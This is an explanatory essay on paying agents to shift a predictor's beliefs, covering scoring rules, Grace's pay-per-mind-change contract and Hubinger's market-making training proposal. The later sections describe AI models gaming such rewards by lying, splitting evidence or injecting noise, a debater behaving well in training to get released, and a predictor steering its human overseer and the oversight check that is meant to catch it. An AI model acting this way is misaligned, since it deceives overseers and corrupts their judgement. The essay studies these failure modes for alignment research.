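# Paying an agent to change a predictor's beliefs: honest information, withholding, noise and manufactured uncertainty

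## What it means to pay for a change of belief

A payment for belief change is an incentive scheme in which an agent earns more the further it shifts somebody's probabilities. Such schemes appear in several fields that rarely cite one another. Economists study advisers whose fee depends on how much the client's opinion moves. In some prediction markets, where traders bet on future events and the price serves as a forecast, each trader's profit depends on how much they improve the current price. Machine-learning researchers reward software agents for observations that contradict the agent's model of its surroundings or make it more precise, and some of them reward language models for each gain in confidence about an answer. The *predictor* is whoever or whatever holds the belief, which may be a client, a market price, another model or the agent's own model.

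Paying for a change of belief is appealing because a payer who can't tell which facts are worth having, and can't watch the agent look for them, can still see a forecast move. But false reports move forecasts too, and so do irrelevant ones if the predictor takes them seriously. How badly this damages the scheme depends on what the payer measures. There are several possible measures, and people easily confuse them because some give the same number as long as the agent is honest.

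### One question, one signal

Suppose a predictor puts the chance that a new bridge will open by June at 50%. This starting probability is the *prior*. An agent has a private yes-or-no signal, perhaps from a conversation with the site engineer. The signal is correct with probability 0.8, whether the true answer is yes or no.

The agent reports a yes. Bayes' rule tells the predictor what to believe now: multiply the prior probability of each answer by the probability that this answer would have produced the report, then rescale so that the results sum to one. For yes, that is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. For no, it is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The total, 0.50, is the probability of hearing a yes at all, and 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8 is the new belief, the *posterior*. A report of no takes the predictor to 0.2 in the same way. (The posterior matches the signal's reliability only because the prior was 50%. Starting from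 10%, the same yes would lift the predictor to about 31%.)

The predictor needs to know how reliable the report is. An agent that reports something other than its signal breaks this assumption, but the predictor can still do the same calculation, with no sign that anything is wrong.

### Measuring what the predictor learned

Information theory measures uncertainty by *entropy*. For a yes-or-no question with probability p of yes, it is

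H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

and the unit is the bit. A belief of 50% has an entropy of 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Certainty has an entropy of zero. A belief of 0.8, or of 0.2, has an entropy of 0.722 bits, so the agent's report removes 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits. The reduction that one expects from an observation, averaged over everything one might observe, is the *mutual information* between the observation and the unknown. *Information gain* is another name for the same quantity.

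The averaging matters. A predictor at 0.8 who hears a no from a second, equally reliable source falls back to 0.5, and entropy rises from 0.722 bits to 1. The predictor has learned something real and is more uncertain than before. *Kullback-Leibler divergence* measures the change from an old belief q to a new belief p without ever going negative:

D(p ‖ q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

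For the bridge, D(0.8 ‖ 0.5) = 0.8 × 0.678 − 0.2 × 1.322 = 0.278 bits, which equals the fall in entropy. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, show that for every signal the expected divergence between posterior and prior equals the expected reduction in entropy. They also show that the same relation holds between other pairs of measures. For example, the expected squared distance between beliefs equals the expected reduction in the variance p(1 − p). Here the squared distance is 0.3² = 0.09, and the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.16. No measure of uncertainty has an expected reduction equal to the expected plain distance between beliefs, which is 0.3 in the example, and an expert whose fee is based on plain distance can exploit this by releasing one finding in pieces.

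Information gain also depends on what the predictor already knows. *Designing Informative Securities* (Chen, Ruberry and Vaughan, 2012) describes a caucus-goer who knows whether a candidate will win Iowa, and a political analyst who knows only whether the general election will go the same way as Iowa. If all four combinations of results are equally likely, either fact alone leaves the candidate's chance of winning the election at 50%, so it carries zero bits about the result. Together the two facts determine the result and carry one bit. Economists call such pieces of information *complements*. Two newspapers that print the same agency story are *substitutes*, because someone who has read one gains little from the other.

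### Scoring a forecast against the outcome

Entropy and divergence take only beliefs as inputs. A payer who will eventually learn the answer can also score the forecast against it. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier (1950) with the first attempt at a rule that a dishonest forecaster couldn't game. Brier's rule charges a penalty of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability of the event and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic rule, which they trace to Good (1952), depends only on the probability the forecast gave to what happened. It pays the forecaster log₂ p if the event happens and log₂(1 − p) if it doesn't. These payments are never positive, but the payer can add any constant without changing the incentives.

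Both rules are *strictly proper*, which means that a forecaster maximises their expected score only by reporting what they believe. Many natural-looking rules lack this property, such as paying the forecaster the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Under that rule, someone who believes an outcome has probability 0.8 expects 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 from an honest report, but 0.80 from claiming certainty.

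The proof for the logarithmic rule is short. Let the forecaster believe p and report q. The expected payment is p log₂ q + (1 − p) log₂(1 − q). An honest report would have earned the same expression with p in place of q inside the logarithms. Subtract the payment for q from the payment for honesty, and the difference is exactly D(p ‖ q). So honesty is best provided that divergence is never negative. To see that it isn't, switch to natural logarithms, which only changes the unit, and use the fact that ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Then

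−D(p ‖ q) = p ln(q/p) + (1 − p) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ (q − p) + (p − q) = 0,

with equality only when q = p.

The proof also gives the expected loss from each misreport. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.8 loses 0.278 bits by understating it as 0.5 and about 0.20 bits by exaggerating it to 0.95.

### Surprise, movement, information and accuracy

Now let the payer reward the agent for what its report does to the predictor. At least four quantities are on offer.

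Without an adjective, *surprise* here means the improbability of the observation under the predictor's forecast, measured as −log₂ of the probability the predictor gave it. The predictor expected a yes half the time, so either report carries 1 bit of surprise. Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, collect eighteen mathematical definitions of the word. They open with a person who expected sun and opens the curtains to find snow. The surprise could lie in the mistaken expectation or in the need to trust the weather forecast less from now on. *Bayesian surprise* is a measure of the second kind, a divergence between prior and posterior. The order of the two beliefs matters because divergence is not symmetric. *Balancing New Against Old Information* (2016) puts the prior first, which for the bridge gives D(0.5 ‖ 0.8) = 0.322 bits.

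*Belief movement* is how far the predictor's probability moves, here 0.3. It is the easiest of the four to observe but only loosely related to usefulness. Frankel and Kamenica consider a person who will act once a probability passes 0.5. Moving that person's probability from 0.49 to 0.9 changes what they do, but moving it from 0.51 to 0.9 doesn't.

*Information gain* is the 0.278 bits already computed.

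*Accuracy gain* is the score of the predictor's new forecast minus the score of the old one, once the answer is known. Under the logarithmic rule, a correct report raises the score by log₂(0.8/0.5) = 0.678 bits and a wrong one lowers it by 1.322 bits. Since an honest report is right 80% of the time, the average gain is again 0.278 bits. Market makers that pay traders by the difference in scores rely on this identity. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2009), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, note that a trader who moves a logarithmic market to their own belief expects a profit proportional to the divergence of the new forecast from the old.

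A contract that pays for information can reward a report that makes the predictor less accurate. Suppose the agent never speaks to the engineer, but tosses a coin and reports the result as though it were the signal. If the predictor takes the report at face value, it moves to 0.8 or 0.2, as it would after an honest report. Surprise is still 1 bit and movement is still 0.3. The divergence, measured from the predictor's own beliefs, is still 0.278 bits, because it depends only on the beliefs before and after the report. Yet the report is now right only half the time, so the average accuracy gain is 0.5 × 0.678 − 0.5 × 1.322 = −0.322 bits, and the predictor would have done better to ignore the agent. Under Brier's rule, an honest report cuts the expected penalty from 0.25 to 0.16, while a coin-flip report raises it to 0.34.

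The loss is D(0.5 ‖ 0.8), the divergence with the beliefs in reverse order, because the true odds are still even but the predictor now forecasts as though they were four to one.

The agent could instead openly toss a coin that both parties know is unrelated to the bridge. The result carries 1 bit of surprise, because the predictor could not have foreseen it, but no information about the bridge, so the predictor's belief stays at 50%. A payer who rewards surprise still pays in full for the toss, which is why a curious agent rewarded this way may sit in front of a television that shows only static.

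| Average per report | Honest report | Coin flip taken at face value | Openly unrelated coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Belief movement | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Divergence, from the predictor's own beliefs | 0.278 bits | 0.278 bits | 0 |
| Actual mutual information with the answer | 0.278 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy gain, logarithmic rule | 0.278 bits | −0.322 bits | 0 |
| Accuracy gain, Brier rule | 0.09 | −0.09 | 0 |

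The middle column is the most important because it shows that anything a payer can compute from the predictor's beliefs alone, without the outcome, is the same as for an honest report. The payer could detect the fraud by calculating mutual information, but that requires knowing how the agent's reports actually relate to the answer, which is what the payer was hoping to buy.

### Why a Bayesian cannot expect to move in a given direction

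If the payer rewards only net movement in one direction, say towards yes, the predictor expects that movement to average zero. Before the report arrives, the predictor expects to end at 0.8 half the time and at 0.2 half the time, which averages to its starting belief of 0.5. The same holds for any signal and any prior, because a predictor who expected to believe 60% tomorrow, on average, would already have reason to believe 60% today. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*.

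A sound forecast can be more likely to fall than to rise, as long as its expected change is zero. Lewis (2023) points out in *Rational predictions often update predictably* that such a forecast may well slide from 10% to 9% to 8% as the days go by. For example, if the question is whether something will happen before a deadline, a forecaster at 10% might have a 98.9% chance of dropping to 9% after another quiet day and a 1.1% chance of jumping to 100% because the event occurs. The average of these outcomes, weighted by their chances, is about 10%.

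The martingale property also implies that a Bayesian's expected belief movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) show this in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measuring movement by the sum of squared changes in a belief p, and uncertainty by p(1 − p). In their example, someone watches two fair coins land one after the other and wonders whether both will be heads. The belief starts at 25%. If the first coin is tails, the belief drops to zero, a squared movement of 1/16. If the first coin is heads, the belief rises to 50% and then goes to 0 or 100%, for a total of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected movement is 3/16. This equals the initial uncertainty, 1/4 × 3/4, and none of that uncertainty remains after both coins land.

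Actual predictors don't always satisfy this equality. Augenblick and Rabin find about 20% more movement than uncertainty reduction among more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events. In a large sports-betting market, they find that the two are close to equal once they remove high-frequency price changes. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, apply the same test to a nationally representative survey of wage expectations and find that average movement is 518% of average uncertainty reduction. Their simulations suggest that measurement error alone is unlikely to explain the gap. A payer who rewards squared movement in such people's beliefs pays about five times as much as their uncertainty reduction warrants, even if nobody lies to them.

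The martingale property concerns what the *predictor* can expect. An agent that has already seen a yes knows which way its report will move the predictor's belief, and an agent that is willing to make things up can choose the direction. The property therefore lets a payer audit a predictor, but it doesn't constrain the agent.

### How the payment can go wrong

The proof that honesty is the best strategy under the logarithmic rule covers only a single payment. A *myopic* agent maximises its next payment and ignores any effect on later ones. A *non-myopic* agent also considers later payments, and may accept a lower payment now for higher ones later. Chen, Reeves and colleagues observe in *Bluffing and Strategic Reticence in Prediction Markets* that a trader's last chance to trade in a logarithmic market is equivalent to facing the plain scoring rule. The trader therefore reports honestly at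 that point, whatever happened before, so any dishonesty must come in earlier trades.

*Withholding* means keeping back or delaying information because it will earn more later or elsewhere. For example, a mechanic who charges by the visit might notice worn brake pads today but not mention them until next month. Chen, Reeves and colleagues call this strategic reticence, and they also apply the term to a trader who moves the price only part of the way to their real belief. *Bluffing* means reporting something false now to profit from correcting it later. For example, a dealer might tell people at a viewing that a painting is a copy, buy it cheaply, and then produce the papers that prove it genuine.

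*Noise injection* adds randomness that carries no information about the question. The owner of a weather app who is paid per click might nudge the displayed chance of rain up and down every hour so that people keep checking. The coin-flip report is also noise injection. It requires no foresight, since a myopic agent will do it if the payer rewards movement in beliefs and collecting the signal takes any effort or money.

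*Manufactured uncertainty* means creating or preserving doubt so that there is belief change left to sell. For example, a tutor paid by the hour tells a pupil that a correct answer looks shaky, then spends the next lesson establishing that it was correct. The tutor could do this without saying anything false, by raising only genuine difficulties and leaving out the replies. An agent can also preserve doubt that already exists. Zhai (2025), in *The Optimal Level of Consultation*, models a seller who wants to keep the client engaged and chooses how precise the client's information will be. In this model, the client with the most central belief, who would intuitively have the most to learn, gets the worst information.

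Which of these is profitable for an agent depends on four features of the payment scheme. The first is what the payer pays for, which may be surprise, movement, information gain or accuracy gain. The second is what the payer checks the report against. This may be the outcome, another participant's report, a later forecast, or only the predictor's own beliefs, in which case the coin-flipper above collects the full fee. The third is how many times the agent gets paid. An agent that is paid for movement and can report twice may move the predictor from 0.8 to 0.5 and back, then charge for a movement of 0.6 even though the predictor ends where it began. The fourth is who controls the predictor. The coin flip worked only because the predictor kept treating the report as 80% reliable. A predictor that kept a record of past reports would soon learn that they were right half the time and stop updating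 on them. An agent that can reset that record, or decide what is hard for its own model to predict, doesn't face that check.

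## An expert paid each time the listener changes their mind

If a client can't judge an expert's answer and doesn't trust the expert, the client can't simply offer a bonus for telling the truth, because the client would have to know the truth to decide whether to pay. Checking the expert's evidence helps only a little. Even if every document is genuine, the expert chooses which ones to show, and on many disputed questions a large enough set of documents includes material for a persuasive case on either side.

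In *How to buy a truth from a liar*, Katja Grace proposed that a client pose a yes-or-no question and pay an expert a fee every time the client changes their mind within an agreed period. Nobody has to find out the true answer. The expert needn't share or understand the client's values, so Grace thinks the contract can work even for questions about what someone ought to do.

Suppose the expert stops while the client holds a conclusion that the expert's complete file would overturn. The expert could then have earned at least one more fee by showing the rest of the file. So an expert who wants the money stops only when the client has reached the conclusion that the complete file supports. The client may not have seen the complete file, though, and the conclusion will be wrong if the file as a whole is misleading.

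### Eight findings about a house

Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 40% chance that a house is worth its price, or odds of 2 to 3. A surveyor has eight findings, six in favour and two against. Each favourable finding doubles the odds and each unfavourable one halves them, so all eight together raise the odds to 32 to 3, a probability of 91%. The buyer takes whatever the surveyor shows at face value and changes their mind whenever the probability crosses 50%.

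If the surveyor hands over the whole file, the buyer changes their mind once. A surveyor who wants more fees starts with one favourable finding, which lifts the buyer to 57%, and follows it with an unfavourable one, which brings the buyer back to 40%. Doing this twice and then adding a third favourable finding produces five changes of mind. With no unfavourable findings left, the surveyor can't earn any more and has no reason to show the other three favourable ones. The buyer ends at 57% instead of the 91% they would have reached after seeing the whole file.

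That is enough for someone who will buy at anything over 50%. A buyer who needs to be 80% sure turns down a house that the full file would have persuaded them to take. So the contract should count a change of mind when the client's belief crosses the probability at which their decision changes.

A client could also pay for the total distance the probability moves, or for the sum of the squared movements. The surveyor's best order of disclosure depends on which measure the client chooses, even if the surveyor eventually shows everything and the buyer always ends at 91%.

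| Order of disclosure | Changes of mind | Total distance | Total squared movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight at once | 1 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Six for, then two against | 1 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Two against, then six for | 1 | 1.03 | 0.66 |
| One at a time, alternating while possible | 5 | 1.20 | 0.19 |

When the surveyor is paid for the distance the buyer's belief moves, alternating between findings for each side more than doubles the payment. When the payment is for squared movement, alternating earns the surveyor the least of the four orders. The surveyor then earns the most by presenting the losing side first, which lowers the buyer's belief to 14% before it jumps to 91%. This is close to bluffing, although every finding is genuine.

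### Forgery, deadlines and other interests

Grace assumes that the client can verify each piece of evidence. Otherwise, an expert could invent a new reason for doubt after every reversal, indefinitely. Even when the client verifies every item, the expert can mislead them with false claims about how the items were chosen. A comment on Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020), which discusses Grace's contract while proposing a way to train AI models, gives an example. A listener wants the sum of 100 numbers. An expert shows two of them, 20 and 30, and says that they are a random sample, which suggests a total of 2,500. Both numbers are in the list, but they are among the largest, and the true total is about 1,000.

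The argument also assumes that the expert never runs out of time. If the surveyor has exactly four meetings with the buyer and makes one disclosure at each, alternating earns four fees and leaves the buyer at 40%, against the house. Any plan that ends with the buyer in favour earns at most three, because someone who starts out against and finishes in favour must change their mind an odd number of times. With a binding deadline and enough evidence on both sides, the number of meetings, rather than the evidence, determines the final conclusion. The client could let the expert continue until there is nothing left to disclose, but then can't know in advance when the answer will arrive.

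Experts may also have private reasons to prefer one answer. Grace replies that if the fees are large enough, an expert's best overall strategy will resemble the best strategy for earning fees. But a surveyor who privately wants to stop the sale can collect four of the five fees and then fall silent, leaving the buyer at 40% and losing only the last fee. A single fee must therefore be worth more to the expert than whatever they would gain from the wrong conclusion.

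Finally, the client's conclusion from the complete file must not depend on the order in which the evidence arrives. A Bayesian satisfies this automatically, but a person who tires or grows attached to their first impression may not. Grace suggests requiring only that the client have some probability of changing their mind after seeing everything. This still gives the expert a reason to show more, but it makes the last fee uncertain, so an expert with other interests has less reason to pursue that fee.

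### Splitting the evidence into small pieces

Hubinger reports that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, eventually found Grace's proposal untenable. A non-myopic expert would earn the most by splitting the information into arbitrarily small chunks.

In the house example, suppose the surveyor can divide each finding into ten equal parts, perhaps by releasing a long inspection report a page at a time. Six favourable parts now raise the buyer's belief to just over 50%. One unfavourable part lowers it below 50%, and one more favourable part raises it above 50% again. The two unfavourable findings provide twenty unfavourable parts, so the surveyor collects 41 fees instead of five for the same evidence.

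A comment on Hubinger's post gives a case where the expert is paid by how far the listener's estimate moves. Someone has flipped a large number of coins, and the listener estimates the number of heads by counting the heads they have seen and adding half the number of coins still covered. Each coin the expert uncovers shifts the estimate by half a head, whichever way it landed. With 100 coins, the estimate moves a total of 50 heads if the expert uncovers them one by one, but about 4 on average if the expert uncovers them all at once.

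Whether splitting pays depends on how the fee grows with the size of a shift. Take a Bayesian listener who also understands how the expert chooses what to release, and call their successive probabilities p₀, p₁, and so on up to pₙ. Their expected change at each step is zero. The expected squared change therefore equals the expected rise in p²:

E[(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²] = E[pₜ₊₁²] − E[pₜ²].

When we sum over all the steps, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving E[pₙ²] − p₀². A probability is never greater than 1, so pₙ² is at most pₙ, whose expected value is p₀. The expected total is therefore at most p₀ − p₀², or p₀(1 − p₀). This bound is the initial uncertainty in the relation that Augenblick and Rabin use to test whether people update rationally. With a 50% prior, the bound is 0.25, however many steps the expert takes.

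Now let the expert move this listener up or down by the same amount s each time, with even chances, until the answer is certain. Each step adds s² to a total that must average 0.25, so the process takes 0.25/s² steps on average. Steps of 50 percentage points need one disclosure, steps of 10 points need 25, and steps of one point need 2,500. If the fee for a shift of size s is s raised to some power a, the expert expects to earn

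0.25 × sᵃ⁻².

If the power is below 2, the expert earns more by using smaller steps, and the expected total grows without limit as s shrinks. At a power of 2, step size makes no difference, and above 2 the expert does best to reveal everything at once. Paying for plain distance means using a power of 1, so the expert expects to earn 0.5 from one big step, 2.5 from steps of 10 points and 25 from steps of one point.

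If the expert has a fixed number of steps n, the cap on squared movement also limits the total distance the belief can move. For a given sum of squares, the total distance is largest when all the steps are equal, so its expected value is at most 0.5 × √n. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir found the exact growth rate in 1977. For large n and a 50% prior, the greatest expected distance is about 0.4 × √n, so 100 steps allow about 4, compared with 0.5 for a single step.

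This explains why Frankel and Kamenica reject plain distance as a measure of information. They require the expected total from two signals to be the same whichever comes first. In the bridge example, with its 50% prior, the predictor might hear both the agent's 80%-reliable report and an official announcement that settles the question. If the announcement comes first, the belief moves by 0.5 and the report adds nothing. If the report comes first, the belief moves by 0.3 and then by another 0.32 on average, a total of 0.62. Squared distance gives an expected total of 0.25 in either order. The expected total for Kullback-Leibler divergence also doesn't depend on the order.

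A fee based on squared distance or divergence therefore removes the reward for splitting, but only if the listener accounts for how the expert chose what to show. The buyer in the table starts with an uncertainty of 0.24, yet the surveyor can generate 0.66 of squared movement because the buyer reads each bundle as though nobody had selected it. With human listeners, splitting may also raise the fee because people in experiments tend to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Ten weak hints can therefore move them further than one strong finding with the same content.

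A client could watch for suspiciously large bills. Augenblick and Rabin point out that a Bayesian who starts at 50% has at most a 5% chance of accumulating more than 5 in squared movement, since a higher chance would push the average above 0.25. They tighten the cutoff to 2.69. But each of the buyer's swings between 40% and 57% adds only about 0.03, so the surveyor could cause around ninety of them before reaching the tighter cutoff.

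Hubinger's solution is to make the expert myopic. He sees the need for this as more a feature than a flaw, because he thinks safe AI training will require some form of myopia anyway. A myopic expert who is paid for how far the listener's belief moves first shows, all at once, everything that pushes in one direction. In the house example, the buyer's confidence rises to 98% after the six favourable findings, then falls to 91% when the surveyor shows the other two. The buyer gets the complete file in two steps but is overconfident after the first, so a buyer who stops listening at that point is worse off than one who received the whole file at once.

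With human experts, a client might approximate myopia by changing the expert after each disclosure. Christiano suggests something similar in *Adversarial collaboration*, which draws partly on discussions with Grace. In his scheme, an employer hires one team to propose a plan and another to criticise it. If the plan fails and the employer wants another round, a new team should write the next plan, so that the original team can't profit from its own rejection. For Grace's contract, this would mean hiring several experts with access to the same file, paying each only once, and preventing them from sharing their fees.

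### Disclosure as entertainment

*Suspense and Surprise* (Ely, Frankel and Kamenica, 2015) studies an author who reveals information over a fixed number of periods to a Bayesian audience that enjoys having its beliefs moved. A period has more *suspense* if the audience's next belief has a higher variance, and more *surprise* if its current belief is further from the previous one. Surprise therefore measures how far beliefs move, not how improbable an observation was. In the baseline version, the audience's enjoyment is the distance between successive beliefs, so the author faces the same problem as an expert who is paid by that distance and is free to spread out the evidence.

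They illustrate the difference with two semifinals from the 2011 US Open tennis tournament. Roger Federer had match points against Novak Djokovic but lost, while Rafael Nadal dominated Andy Murray from the start. Both matches removed all doubt about the winner, but the estimated chances swung much further in the first. An expert paid for how far the listener's beliefs move would therefore earn more from reporting on the Federer match.

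An author who maximises suspense keeps the answer hidden until the last period. Uncertainty declines steadily, and plot twists become larger but less likely as the end approaches. If the author maximises surprise instead and there are many periods, the audience's belief shifts only a little in each, uncertainty may rise as well as fall, and the audience sometimes learns the answer before the end.

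Ely and colleagues note that this last feature makes the plan hard to carry out. Suppose the audience is 95% sure of the answer, and the author's plan is either to confirm it now or to introduce a doubt. Confirming it ends the movement in the audience's beliefs, so an author who cares only about movement will always introduce the doubt. An audience that knows this will stop reacting to the doubts. Ely and colleagues describe an extreme case from earlier work by John Geanakoplos, in which someone tries to choose a day for a hanging that will surprise the prisoner. Without a way to commit to a plan in advance, no surprise is possible in equilibrium. The expected earnings from small steps that I derived above therefore assume an expert who can commit.

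Gradual release can be worth the client's money. Ely and colleagues mention a model by Johannes Hörner and Andrzej Skrzypacz in which an informed agent sells what they know to an investor. Selling it gradually gives the agent the strongest incentive to acquire the information. If a client forces the surveyor to hand over everything for one small fee, the surveyor may not look very hard.

### A listener who won't admit a change of mind

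The client can cheat too. A buyer could listen to all of the surveyor's evidence, insist that they still think the house is overpriced, pay nothing, and then buy it. To prevent this, Grace proposes that the client agree in advance to act on their current stated view if the period ends without further evidence. If the question doesn't affect any decision, the client can promise to bet on the stated view instead.

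This makes denial costly, by an amount that depends on the client's confidence. Suppose the buyer gains £10,000 from buying a good house and loses £10,000 from buying a bad one. If the buyer is 57% confident that the house is good, buying it is worth £1,429 on average, so they would forgo the house rather than admit to a change of mind if the fees were higher than that. At 91%, buying is worth £8,286, so the buyer is more willing to concede the last fee. The surveyor therefore has a reason to show the three favourable findings that earned nothing earlier. The fee needs to be large compared with what the expert would gain from the client reaching the wrong answer, but small compared with what the client would gain from reaching the right one.

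The commitment also does little to enforce the fees along the way. A buyer who is confident that more evidence is coming can keep saying no each time their mind changes, then admit to a change only at the end, paying one fee instead of five. The surveyor can respond only by threatening to stop early, while the buyer is still saying no and would have to reject the house.

People have reasons to understate their changes of mind even when they owe no fee for them. Christiano (2018), in *Epistemic incentives and sluggish updating*, considers a forecaster, Bob, who gave a 75% chance of a recession in January and believes 50% in February. Observers often judge a forecaster by comparing earlier statements with later ones, so moving immediately to 50% looks like an admission that January's forecast was bad. If Bob sticks to 75%, he may still turn out to look right if there is a recession. He might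 compromise by saying 70% this week and a little less later.

If the fee is based on squared movement, the client can pay less by reporting a change of mind gradually. Going from 75% to 50% in one step costs the client 0.0625 units, but going there in five steps of five percentage points costs 0.0125 in total. Squaring removes the expert's reward for splitting evidence, but it also lets the client cut the fee by 80% in this case by splitting the reported change. Under a fee based on plain distance, the client pays the same either way.

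Christiano thinks this usually happens through unconscious bias, not deliberate misreporting. If he is right, Grace's bet is only a partial remedy, because people whose bias has led them to believe 70% will bet accordingly. He is also wary of penalising sluggishness, because people might respond by not updating at all and because a sound forecast can look sluggish, like Lewis's, which slides from 10% to 9% to 8%.

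### A sceptical listener who pays nothing

Economists have a much older answer to selective evidence that doesn't involve paying the expert to change the listener's mind. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that a buyer can sometimes force a seller to disclose everything by assuming the worst about whatever the seller leaves out.

Suppose each seller has a certificate that grades their product from 1 to 4, with each grade equally likely. Sellers can hide their certificates but can't alter them. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would expect a grade of 2.5, so sellers with a 3 or a 4 would do better to show their certificates. Buyers would then assume that a silent seller had a 1 or a 2, an average of 1.5, so sellers with a 2 would also want to disclose. Only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain, and buyers can identify them by their silence.

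This reasoning works only if buyers know which way the seller wants to push them and know that the seller has a certificate. If only half of sellers have one, some honest sellers are silent because they have nothing to show, and sellers with a 1 or a 2 can hide among them. Buyers who understand this expect an average grade of about 2.17 from a silent seller. Even a seller with a 2 does better by saying nothing, so half of the certificates stay hidden.

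Grace's contract is more useful when the client doesn't know what evidence the expert has or which answer the expert prefers. Where scepticism works, it is cheaper and reveals more, because the client learns the whole file and not just enough to settle the conclusion.

A client can also apply some scepticism under Grace's contract. When the surveyor stops after five disclosures, with the buyer at 57%, the buyer can infer that no unfavourable findings remain, because disclosing one would have earned the surveyor another fee. Any findings the surveyor still holds must favour the house, so the buyer can raise their estimate without seeing them.

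## A model trained to move another model's prediction

Under Grace's contract, the client has to follow every disclosure and admit to every change of mind. Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* gives that work to machine-learning models. One model predicts what a person will conclude after reading a series of arguments. Another writes the arguments, and its reward for each one is the distance the prediction moves. The person gives a verdict only at the end. After training, Hubinger discards the model that argues and keeps the one that predicts. If training has gone well, that model can immediately report what the person would believe after hearing everything relevant, even on questions where the person couldn't have judged an answer given without arguments.

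### The training loop

Hubinger calls the predictor M, the model that argues Adv, and the human H. In the simplest version the question has a yes-or-no answer, and M outputs the probability that H will finally say yes. Training on one question runs as follows:

1. M reads the question and any arguments so far, and outputs a probability pₜ.
2. Adv, which can also put questions to M, writes an argument meant to move M's next prediction as far as possible.
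3. The argument joins the transcript and M predicts again. The loop repeats until M's prediction stops changing, or for a set number of rounds.
4. H reads the transcript and gives a final probability, p*.

Each model then receives a loss for each round, which training tries to make as small as possible:

Loss for M = −p* log pₜ − (1 − p*) log(1 − pₜ)

Loss for Adv = −|pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|

Neither M's loss nor Adv's loss contains the true answer. M's loss is the logarithmic scoring rule with H's final belief in place of the outcome. M therefore minimizes its loss by predicting p*, and any other prediction pₜ increases the loss by D(p* ‖ pₜ). Adv's loss is the negative of the plain distance between two successive predictions, so larger movements are better.

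Suppose M's initial prediction is 0.4. Adv's first argument raises it to 0.7, a counterargument lowers it to 0.6, and nothing Adv can add changes it further. Adv's rewards for the two arguments are 0.3 and 0.1. H reads both arguments and settles on 0.6, so the losses on M's three predictions are 0.117, 0.033 and 0 bits above the minimum. M will learn to start closer to 0.6 on similar questions, which leaves Adv less reward to gain by moving its prediction.

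Adv's reward depends on M's forecast of H's final belief, not on H's belief at the time. The house buyer took each finding at face value, but an M that could foresee the rest of the surveyor's file would already forecast 91%, so one finding wouldn't change its forecast.

For questions with longer answers, M assigns a probability to every text H might write, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to H's actual answer. Adv's reward becomes the divergence of M's new distribution from its old one.

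### The trader behind Adv's reward

Hubinger derives the reward from a trader who can influence the event they are betting on. Let a share that pays $1 if the event happens cost p dollars, and a share that pays $1 if it doesn't cost 1 − p. A trader with a budget B can take some action a that changes the event's probability to pₐ, and can buy shares beforehand. Their expected return is

B × max(pₐ/p, (1 − pₐ)/(1 − p)),

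which is largest when pₐ is as far from p as the trader can push it.

At a price of 20 cents, a trader can buy 50 shares in the event for $10. If the trader then raises its probability to 60%, those shares are worth $30, a profit of $20. Pushing the probability down to zero would earn only $2.50, because $10 buys 12.5 shares against the event, which would then be worth $12.50. Per percentage point, an upward push from 20% is therefore four times as profitable as a downward one. Adv, by contrast, gets the same reward for equal movement in either direction.

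If the price is stable even though traders can interfere with the event, presumably no available action would change the probability much, or a trader would already have bought shares and taken that action. Hubinger takes the event to be "H ends up saying yes", so the interfering actions are arguments. A stable prediction from M should then be what H would believe after hearing every argument Adv could make, including those Adv never made.

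### Myopia, cross-examination and oversight

This reasoning assumes that Adv is myopic, choosing each argument for the reward that argument alone will earn. A far-sighted Adv could split its evidence into small pieces, as Christiano feared the expert would, or make a false claim and then earn a second reward by exposing it.

Hubinger sees an advantage over debate, a 2018 proposal in which two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, because he expects the myopia his scheme needs to be easier to verify. A debater has to plan several moves ahead, so a developer can only require that it ignore *other* debates. A debater that cared about them might behave well in training in order to be released. To rule this out, the developer would have to find out whether the model's planning stops at the end of the debate. Adv must not plan ahead at all, and Hubinger expects it to be easier to detect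 whether a model plans than how far ahead it plans. This is his judgement about inspection tools, which he doesn't test.

Myopia doesn't stop Adv from lying, since one lie may move M further than any true argument. Hubinger therefore attaches to each argument a frozen copy of the version of Adv that wrote it. In the next round, Adv can question the copy or inspect its internal workings. If Adv finds a lie and can show this to H, M's prediction should return to roughly where it was before the lie, and Adv receives a large reward for exposing it. Once M has learnt that lies are always exposed, they no longer change its forecast of H's final view, so Adv receives no reward for lying.

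Cross-examination does not check M, the model people will use. M's predictions may influence H, so a non-myopic M, one that looks ahead, could steer H towards whatever is easiest to predict. Hubinger adds a penalty to each model's loss, equal to the probability that H, with M's help, assigns to that model being non-myopic. Hubinger hopes that M's help will improve as training goes on, and that the check will catch non-myopia when it first appears. But M is helping to judge itself, so the penalty would do little against an M that had already learnt to mislead H.

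### Coins that Adv keeps covered

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubts that training would reach the intended result. If M predicts the right answer from the start and never changes its prediction, Adv gets no reward.

His example uses the coins from the previous section, with H as the listener who counts each covered coin as half a head. M and Adv can see how every coin landed. Suppose there are far more coins than rounds and about half are heads. Adv can then uncover a random coin each round, which moves M's prediction almost as far as it moves H's count, because M can't know which coin comes next.

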